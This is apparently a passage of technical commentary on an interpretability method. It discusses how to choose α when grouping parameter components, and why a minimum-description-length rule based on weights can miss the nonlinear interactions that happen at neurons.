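The researchers suggest choosing α by deciding how often two equally common pieces should occur together before they count as one component. Someone who decides on half the time would choose α = 5 for 1,024 groups. This method is sensible, but the user has to choose the boundary and then find the α that produces it. The MDL principle was attractive because it seemed to make that choice unnecessary.

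A more basic problem is that the rule measures weights, while the researchers want a short description of the network's computation. They regard a short description of the weights in use as only a proxy for it. The two can differ because of the nonlinear steps between the matrices. Suppose two pieces each carry a yes-or-no property. If they write to separate neurons, one can explain each piece on its own. If they write to the same neurons, the result may be different for each of the four combinations, and an explanation has to cover them all. The ranks and the numbers of uses can be the same in both cases, so the rule can give both the same score.

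The researchers' early investigation suggests that their pieces interact more simply than the worst case would allow, though they call the evidence far from definitive. These interactions could decide whether a circular feature's two coordinates should be treated as a unit, because the best reason to do so is the multiplication that adds angles. That multiplication happens at the neurons, and neither the rank of a matrix nor a count of its uses captures it.
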